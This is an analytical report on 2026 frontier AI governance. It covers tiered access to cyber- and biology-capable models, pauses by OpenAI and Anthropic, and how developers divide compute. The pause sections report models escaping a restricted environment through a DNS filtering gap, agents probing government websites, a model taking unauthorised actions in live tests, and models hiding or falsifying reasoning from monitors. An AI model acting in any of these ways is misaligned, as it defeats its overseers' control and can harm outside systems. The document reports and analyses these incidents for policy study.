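On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, or most requests about biology and chemistry, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. They do the same with suspected distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic said the filters passed requests to the older model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos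 5 ran without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic separated the two versions only by risk and charged the same price for both, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It now cited more than 1,000 hours of paid outside testing, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the filters in all cases. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Within weeks, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and US export controls interrupted access to both models. DIGIT reports that when access to Mythos 5 resumed on 26 June, it went first to a group of American organisations, while other partners in the US and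 abroad had to wait.

Anthropic introduced a formal application process for Mythos-class models on 6 October, with three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Breaking into systems with the owner's permission, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
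| Specialized Access | The same for critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic reviews each new applicant organisation in depth, together with the US government. Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

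A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Because these requirements are concrete, a firm can check what it lacks before it applies.

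Some customers can benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Anthropic can approve a managed service, in which a security firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another route, a scanning product that uses Mythos 5 to search business customers' own code for flaws and suggest patches.

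For most work, the public version, Fable, performs almost as well as Mythos, which uses the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6 percent for the current Fable and 75.3 percent for the current Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. Fable is less useful to people whose ordinary work triggers its filters.

### GPT-Rosalind and biology

Anthropic offers scientists free credits, but biologists and chemists have to use its Opus models because Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic is setting up a separate programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants.

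OpenAI built a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for tasks such as analysing genes and proteins, planning experiments and finding drug targets, and launched it on 16 April 2026. The first users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute, a research organisation. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI reserves access for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health, and maintain strong security and governance controls. At launch it accepted only business customers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. It has since widened access for eligible organisations and opened a route for government and public-health teams to get access.

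OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* directs applicants to a route for their organisation or laboratory, where only approved people may use GPT-Rosalind, the specialised model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a less specialised tier that lets vetted organisations use the company's general-purpose models for biology. Anyone can use a free plugin that connects those general-purpose models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI therefore restricts the specialised model more tightly than the databases and software that biologists already use.

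Screening institutions makes more sense in biology than in security. Dangerous biological work usually needs a laboratory, and a developer can ask who runs it and what safety rules it follows, whereas a skilled security researcher may have only a laptop. Biological harm is also harder to undo, because nobody can patch a pathogen the way a software company can often patch a flaw within days.

### The case for tiers

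Controlled access predates the current programmes. In *Structured Access*, a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane argued that developers could let people use an AI system through an interface the developer controls, instead of giving them the system itself. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) set out a scale from fully closed to fully open systems, with hosted and API access in between. Fable and Mythos are a single model offered at two points on that scale. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls Glasswing "a differential access program", because what people get depends on who they are.

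The main argument for this is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic expected other developers' models to match Mythos's hacking skill before long, and some of those developers might not restrict access. If the companies that maintain browsers and operating systems can use such a model first, they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar one. Everyone who installs the fixes benefits, including people who could never get access to the model.

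Tiers also allow dual-use work, which can protect or harm depending on who does it, to continue. Without them, a developer has to set the same restrictions for everybody. Strict restrictions would stop professional testers from doing their jobs, and loose ones would help criminals. Tiers help only if the developer can tell the testers from the criminals.

### What screening errors add up to

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a trusted tier and 100 of them intend to misuse it. The table uses invented error rates to show how three kinds of screening would perform.

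| Screening | Misusers approved, out of 100 | Legitimate applicants refused, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate: approves 5% of misusers, refuses 10% of legitimate applicants | 5 | 990 |
| Strict: approves 1% of misusers, refuses 30% of legitimate applicants | 1 | 2,970 |
| Moderate, and everyone refused tries once more | About 10 | 99 |

Strict screening keeps out four more misusers than moderate screening, but turns away 1,980 more legitimate applicants, or 495 for each misuser. That could be worthwhile for a model that helps design pathogens, but it looks much worse for one that helps check patches, because the 495 legitimate applicants might have prevented more harm than the one misuser would have caused.

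Second attempts let in most of the people refused by mistake, but they also double the number of misusers who get in. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI allows no retries or appeals for Daybreak verification, and its support staff can't override a result. Errors are probably less random than assumed in the table. A person whose passport the software can't read will probably fail again, and a criminal with a convincing false identity may well pass the first time. An appeal to a human reviewer with new evidence would therefore help more than repeating the same check.

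OpenAI has admitted to one error. It removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access while correcting a fault in its verification process, apologised, and invited those it had emailed to reapply under the current rules. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user describes having access for more than a month, losing it and then failing the new check. Such posts show how a refusal without an appeal affects someone, but not how common the problem is.

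Misusers can also get in through other people's accounts. In the moderate case, OpenAI or Anthropic would approve 8,910 legitimate applicants. If thieves took over one in a thousand of those accounts in a year, they would have about nine, compared with the five misusers who got through the screening. This is a good reason to make account security part of a tier. Since September OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that a thief can't copy by stealing a password.

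### Objections and replies

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that the two companies now help decide which security firms can compete. Before Anthropic had a formal process, organisations spent two months lobbying it for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also points out that selective access lets the companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. OpenAI answered in April that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that identity checks and other objective criteria should replace personal judgment. That is a good answer for its lower tier, but for its top tier OpenAI still picks a small group and considers how useful each applicant is to others. Anthropic's published evidence requirements make favouritism easier to spot, but Anthropic also judges whether applicants have met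 them.

Small organisations have less money, fewer certificates and nobody to lobby for them. Both companies have responded with subsidies. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. Credits solve the cost problem, but they don't help a two-person firm that can't show the evidence required for access. Defense Access, which is open to individuals and has a two-day target, probably does more for such firms, although it excludes the offensive testing that some of them do for a living.

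Foreign organisations may also find it harder to get the strongest tiers because the US government influences who receives them. A hospital in Kenya or a bank in Brazil still benefits when an American company patches software they all use. But nobody at that company will look for flaws in the bank's own payment system, and the bank may have to wait for a tool that its American competitors already have. Glasswing's expansion to more than fifteen countries reduces this gap but leaves most countries out. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, but to test the model rather than to defend British networks.

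Outsiders can also gain access to a restricted model. Anthropic limited Mythos to about 50 carefully chosen organisations. On 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. They had not used it for cybersecurity, according to the summary in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

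If 200 member organisations each fill the 25 places that Specialized Access allows, 5,000 people can use the model, and Anthropic relies on their employers to confirm that they have passed background checks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists stolen credentials among seven security risks of letting outside evaluators into a developer's systems. The controls it recommends, such as time-limited access to only what the work requires, would suit customers too. Anthropic already requires 30 days of data retention by default for Mythos models, which may help it notice a stolen account.

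Finally, a developer can restrict only its own models. Anthropic examined the flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to find, and noted that other models could find them too. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. This suggests that some of what the filters block is already available elsewhere, though it doesn't show that Kimi matches Mythos on harder work. OpenAI said in February that capable open-weight models would arrive soon, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders first. On that view, the restriction only has to last until the important flaws are fixed, but fixing flaws can take much longer than finding them. In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, all in the core of one popular operating system. OpenAI was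 still working with others to fix them.

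## When developers have delayed or paused

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their work on new models at least twice. A company can halt training, testing, use by staff or public release, and often continues the others when it stops one. Safety frameworks describe when a developer should hold back, but most of these halts followed an accident or a new view of how much protection was enough.

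### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let jobs resume one at a time as it judged them safe. Its two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, shows that the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was also on hold until smaller runs gave more evidence of alignment, and that many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for stricter security. OpenAI gave no date for the large run, and it released Astra sixteen days after publication.

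The second pause began after a research model, looking up information inside a restricted environment on 20 September, found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. The model used the gap to contact a public chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff stepped in about three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed. OpenAI considered the event less serious than earlier ones, but on 25 September it announced that it had paused training, evaluation and internal use involving tools for its newest models. ChatGPT and the API kept running.

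Hours before that announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the pause to those incidents, but TechSpot notes that OpenAI's incident report ties it to the escape on 20 September.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition outsiders could not test. It restarted on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause, and barred internet access during frontier training. It disclosed this on 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.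 It is unclear whether OpenAI had fixed them before it restarted. The company abandoned the training run that produced the escape. The model had escaped even though its training already penalised such behaviour, so OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment work.

### Anthropic's pause and its later delays

Anthropic also paused some training that summer but disclosed it only afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic took the position that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The dates make it likely that some training had already stopped when Anthropic made the first statement.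 Both statements can be true, because a company can stop some training to repair its systems without concluding that its models are too dangerous to develop. Still, anyone who read the first statement would have assumed that training was continuing as usual.

Anthropic paused some AI training after cybersecurity tests in which Claude models acted on the live internet. In one test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic said the model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it wasn't. The company had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Those criteria applied to the teams, and it is less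 clear what ended the pause in training.

On 30 November Amodei announced three more delays:

- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

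Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the release is delayed by six weeks. However, the essay passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* describes a six-week pause on pretraining. The pause on release has no stated length and ends when the classifiers improve.

Anthropic delayed pretraining to give itself time to secure its weights and improve its alignment work, and said it could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month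 lead, but the finished model may be delayed by less than that because researchers can keep preparing the run while they wait.

### Published thresholds and private judgment

| Decision | Did it follow from a published threshold? | What could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Partly. Astra might have reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, but the break-in came first | OpenAI's account of its changes, and reviews by outside groups it chose |
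| OpenAI, September | Apparently not. A model escaped from a restricted environment | OpenAI's incident report, and the weaknesses METR and Redwood found |
| Anthropic, summer | Apparently not. Models misbehaved in outside tests | Anthropic's account, and a planned review by METR |
| Anthropic, November, pretraining | No. The company adopted a higher standard for its next models | Very little, unless evaluators inside the company report on it |
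| Anthropic, November, release | Unclear. The classifiers fell short of a standard Anthropic has not spelled out | Whether new models appear, but not how the classifiers perform |

Both companies used "we" when they announced these decisions, so the public doesn't know which person or committee made them, or whether anyone objected. OpenAI has been more specific about individual research jobs. If its monitoring raises a top-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the job if they can't.

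A published threshold had its clearest effect on 7 August, when OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra because it decided the model might have reached "Critical". The two-week pause is harder to attribute to the threshold, because OpenAI also cites the break-in. Altman explained the new measures by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety, which describes a judgment rather than a rule. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach beyond its current framework.

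The thresholds didn't suit this case well, because they classify a model by its abilities, but the September escape exposed a fault in the environment around the model. Also, nobody can test a model before its pretraining starts, so a delay at that stage has to be based on a forecast or on the state of the company's security.

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, PC Gamer reports. The current version requires a delay when Anthropic has a significant lead, but if leads rarely exceed a few months, that clause may not have applied in November. Anthropic therefore seems to have waited longer than its policy required, after dropping a promise that might have required the wait. A voluntary delay can protect people just as well while it lasts, but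 the company can end it without showing anyone that the problem has gone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Nolan about the summer's pauses, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Keeping the strongest models in-house

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen sources, who describe models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading reasoning for the monitors. Some sources think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

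The report described doubts and arguments, and neither company announced a new halt in response. Outsiders can't check how bad the test results were, because the sources are anonymous and the models are unreleased. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to the delay in pretraining.

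Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from criminals who trick a public model or take over a customer's account. The public could still benefit from some of the results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and other mathematicians can build on the proof without access to the model.

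Keeping a model in-house does much less to prevent loss of control. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the cyber guardrails of the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face. The AI news site Transformer concludes more broadly that models are running without guardrails inside AI companies. In July OpenAI also had to take a misaligned model offline while it built new safeguards, although only its own staff had been using it. Mowshowitz praised the company for doing so and reporting it candidly. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use. An internal model may even have more opportunity to do damage, because it can work close to the company's code, its research and the weights of other models.

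Using a model only in-house also concentrates its benefits. A company whose best model speeds up its own research gains an advantage over everyone who has to use an older one, and a hospital or a small security firm gets only the products the company chooses to make. Independent researchers lose the chance to find faults that the developer missed. Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Altman warned in September against both losing control of AI and concentrating its power in a few hands. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI has a financial interest in this argument because it earns its money by selling access, but the argument could still be right.

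Using a model only in-house helps a great deal if the greater danger is misuse by the public. If the greater danger is that the model itself is hard to control, the company also has to restrict its own use, as Anthropic did with one model in November. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on better ones.

### Why each company may prefer to continue

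Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each must decide whether to wait while it improves its safeguards. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented.

| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting too and 4 by taking the lead. If B continues, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by keeping up. A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited.

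With these numbers, A does better by continuing if B is waiting, so A has reason to wait only if it expects B to notice and respond. Suppose the values are monthly, and B waits only as long as it believes A is waiting. If A continues in secret, it gains one extra point a month until B finds out. After that, A gets 1 point a month instead of 3, losing two points for every month the joint pause would have lasted. A gains by cheating if B is slow to notice or the pause is nearly over, so two companies would do better to end a joint pause when both meet a stated condition than on a fixed date.

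A's preferences could also differ from those assumed in these numbers. If A thinks that a model trained without better safeguards could do serious damage, leading alone might be worth only 2. Then A would rather wait, provided B does. If A is 60 percent sure that B will wait, waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. At 40 percent, waiting is worth 1.2 and continuing 1.4. Reliable information about B's plans can therefore determine whether A waits.

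Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads, according to Quartz (2026). It said a credible slowdown would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification is difficult because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

But both companies have since paused alone, so waiting alone must sometimes be worth more to them than 0. A company whose models keep escaping has its own reasons to stop and fix its systems, and a short pause does it little harm. Nolan also notes that the two were preparing to sell shares and seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously. Amodei calls the hoped-for effect a "Race to the Top", in which recruits choose Anthropic for some safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest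 in it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this. Amodei weakens the case for staying in front by acknowledging that being ahead accelerates the field and that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

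Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting in September. To match Anthropic's current delay, OpenAI would need to know whether the pretraining run has started, what standard Anthropic must meet first, and how quickly OpenAI would hear if Anthropic began early. Being "satisfied" with progress by January doesn't provide any of this information.

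## How a developer divides compute between research, products and safety

When a developer halts one training run, its chips become available for other work. How much the halt slows the company down therefore depends on how it divides its compute, which has five uses:

total compute = final training runs + experiments + inference for customers + internal use of models by staff + safety work

Final training runs produce the models that a company releases. Experiments are the other runs, many of them small or unsuccessful, that researchers use to learn what to put into a final run. Internal use means staff using models to write code, check results or run experiments.

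The terms in the sum overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to attempt each task. A researcher's coding agent that launches an experiment belongs to two categories at once. Safety work overlaps with all four other terms, because they describe activities and safety is a purpose. The table shows an invented company with 100 units of compute.

| Use | Units | Units that serve safety |
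|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10 | 1, training the model to keep to its restrictions |
| Experiments | 35 | 3, run by safety teams |
| Inference for customers | 40 | 4, for filters and monitors |
| Internal use | 15 | 2, for safety researchers' agents |

This company could report that 3 percent of its compute goes to safety, counting only the safety teams' experiments, or 10 percent, counting the whole last column. If it left compute for customers out of the total, the same three units of experiments would be 5 percent. All three figures would be true, so a stated safety share means little unless the company says what it counted and what it divided by.

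### Estimates of the split

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Most of the R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI has since published figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in January 2026.

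| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D as a share of the two | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | About $2 billion | 71% | Estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Prospectus |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Prospectus |

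Z.ai had revenue of only $27 million in those six months. A company with few customers spends little on inference, so a high research share may be due more to low sales than to the company's priorities.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. The estimate starts from a reported margin of 33 percent on 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, which implies that inference cost $8.8 billion that year. It assumes that inference spending rose in step with revenue, which gives 6.1 ÷ 13.1 × 8.8 = $4.1 billion for the GPT-5 months, and adds $0.2 billion for other equipment. The paper's 90 percent range for the margin in those months is 25 to 45 percent, which puts inference spending between $3.3 billion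 and $4.5 billion on $6 billion of revenue.

The assumption about revenue is the weak point, because free users need chips and pay nothing. Sevilla and colleagues calculate that free users accounted for 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. They also suspect that OpenAI recorded some of this as sales and marketing, which would explain why press reports of its marketing costs vary so widely. Anyone who took the inference line in the accounts as the full cost of serving the public could miss half of it.

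The newest figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and an amendment filed a week later. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). They cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Sacra's investor-research profile *Anthropic*, which cites the amendment. Revenue was 2.08 times this expense in the second quarter but only 1.72 times in the third, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices.

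These filings allow a rough check on the press reports, whose two Anthropic figures for 2025 add up to $6.8 billion. The amended prospectus gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months, so the totals agree if the fourth quarter cost about $2.4 billion. That is plausible, since the third quarter cost $2.0 billion, but it supports only the total and not the split between the two figures.

For 2026, the compute expense line covers both research and customers, and there is no easy way to separate them. R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D spending in the first half at $9.74 billion, which is more than its entire compute bill because R&D also includes things like salaries. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion, but compute and R&D add up to $18.7 billion. If both figures are parts of operating costs, they overlap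 by at least $1.7 billion, which is compute used for research. Research therefore accounts for between 19 and 100 percent of the compute bill, a range too wide to show how Anthropic divides compute between research and customers.

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that investors now expect the sale in 2027. The prospectus may well combine the same costs, and even if it separated them, the dollar amounts would not show how OpenAI divides its chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, explains that the company trains its frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines. So a dollar spent on research probably buys less raw capacity than a dollar spent on serving customers.

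### Who assigns the chips

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described in a 2025 interview how the company divides its compute. Senior leadership sets the split between research and products. The heads of research divide their share among projects, and a small team reassigns chips as some projects wind down and others start.

OpenAI's researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project, according to The American Bazaar's summary of a Financial Times report. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that people working on anything other than large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, increasingly had requests refused or got too little computing capacity to test their ideas. People whose requests were refused have more reason to talk to a newspaper than those whose requests were granted, but the procedure they describe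 fits Brockman's account.

A compute grant that is too small can be worse than a refusal. If an idea shows its value only in a run on 1,000 chips, a team given 100 will spend months on it and have nothing to show, and its next request will look weaker. Whoever sets the size of the first grant therefore often decides which ideas get a fair test.

Anthropic spent years building software that matches each job to a suitable type of chip across several cloud providers, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The software lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier, but someone still has to decide which jobs matter most.

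Google also has to decide how much computing capacity to keep for itself and how much to sell to a competitor. It runs its Gemini models on its own chips, and has agreed to host Anthropic's work under a commitment of at least $121.3 billion. Anthropic warns investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". If Google gave more capacity to its own products, Anthropic could have less to divide between research, products and safety. Forlini reports that Anthropic is now leasing its own data centres, partly to depend less on these companies.

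### Shifting compute towards ChatGPT

In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on important tests, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. The first projects OpenAI shelved were commercial products: advertising, shopping agents and Pulse, a personal assistant.

Research outside language models also suffered. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected, and OpenAI quietly wound down other projects over the year. One senior employee said staff on such projects felt like second-class citizens next to "the main bets".

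Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led work on reasoning, left OpenAI in January 2026 after the company repeatedly turned down his requests for more resources. Tworek wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new information without losing what it learned before. The requests ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought OpenAI's existing approach to language models was more promising. The two researchers disagreed about which research would work, and they could have had the same dispute at a company with no products.

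Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that foundational research "remains central" and still uses most of the company's compute. The complaints and his reply could both be true if OpenAI counts work on the next language model as foundational research, because research's share of compute can then stay high while work outside language models shrinks. A figure for research as a whole would not show the change that led Tworek to leave.

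Developers have a financial incentive to give compute to products. Friar writes that OpenAI's revenue has tracked its compute, both growing about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, and believes that more chips would have brought in customers faster. The correlation doesn't establish that, because rising revenue also lets a company buy more chips. Anthropic is also under pressure to earn revenue because it has $69.8 billion of fixed purchase commitments and lease payments due in the twelve months after September 2026, about twice its revenue in the first nine months of that year.

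But both companies also expect research to decide who wins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, so cutting research to serve more customers would put its later revenue at risk.

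### Models at work in research

Research now also competes with customers for inference. In late March 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $14 of inference a day, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about the figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median was more than $600 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users each passed $7,000 a day. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the October median at $2,400 a day.

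The fourfold rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits the trend Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Token counts show a similar rise over a longer period. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median researcher at OpenAI produced more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Staff in legal roles produced 13 times as many.

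All the dollar figures use the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, so the figures overstate what it spends, but they approximate what it could have charged for the same tokens if it had buyers. Every 1,000 researchers who each use $2,400 of tokens a day would use $600 million a year, assuming 250 working days.

In return, the company gets something like extra staff. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every human workday. An agent's hour is not equal to a person's. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

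Until recently, salaried staff did the research work and a team's chips went to experiments. Agents run on the same chips, so a team that runs more agents may have fewer chips left to test what the agents propose. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit on research as agents remove other limits. Its experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but it had also acquired many more chips, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

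### What happens to chips that a safety rule frees

OpenAI's September report shows that the company's compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the summer's first restrictions on research jobs, which took effect on 20 July.

On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments. Over the next week the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, an increase equal to about 85 percent of the drop. These percentages imply that, for every 100 chips the two groups had at the start, Astra-class models went from about 25 to 10 and other models from about 75 to 87.

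Total use therefore fell by only 2 or 3 percent. OpenAI concludes that "compute remains valuable and flexible" and naturally goes to other uses when new controls block one. The data cover only reinforcement learning during one week, so they don't show what a longer or wider restriction would do. But they suggest that a company can obey a strict rule about one model without slowing its overall research much. If a pause is meant to free chips for safety work, the rule would have to require it, because researchers already have other projects waiting.

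### Measuring compute for safety

OpenAI has disclosed one partial figure. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips assigned to reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. This figure covers only one class of model, over 18 days in which much ordinary training had stopped. If a company uses 20 of a programme's 100 chips for safety tests, then cuts the programme to 30 chips without changing the tests, safety's share rises from 20 to 67 percent. OpenAI also needed these tests in order to resume normal training, so the same runs served its release schedule.

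The simplest way to measure how much compute a developer gives to safety is as a share of its total. OpenAI did this in 2023 when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to a new alignment team. Shares make companies of different sizes comparable, but they can fall even as the compute used for safety grows. OpenAI's total compute rose from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to about 1.9 in 2025. If safety's share had halved from 10 to 5 percent over that year (invented figures), safety teams' compute would still have grown from 60 megawatts to about 95.

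The absolute amount avoids that problem, and a researcher can use it to work out what size of experiment is possible. But 95 megawatts may be ample for one model and far too little for ten that run day and night. Good engineering can also make the amount look worse. If a team finds a way to monitor conversations just as well with a tenth of the chips, the company's safety compute goes down. If the amount is in dollars, a company that pays more for short-term capacity, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, will report higher spending without doing more work.

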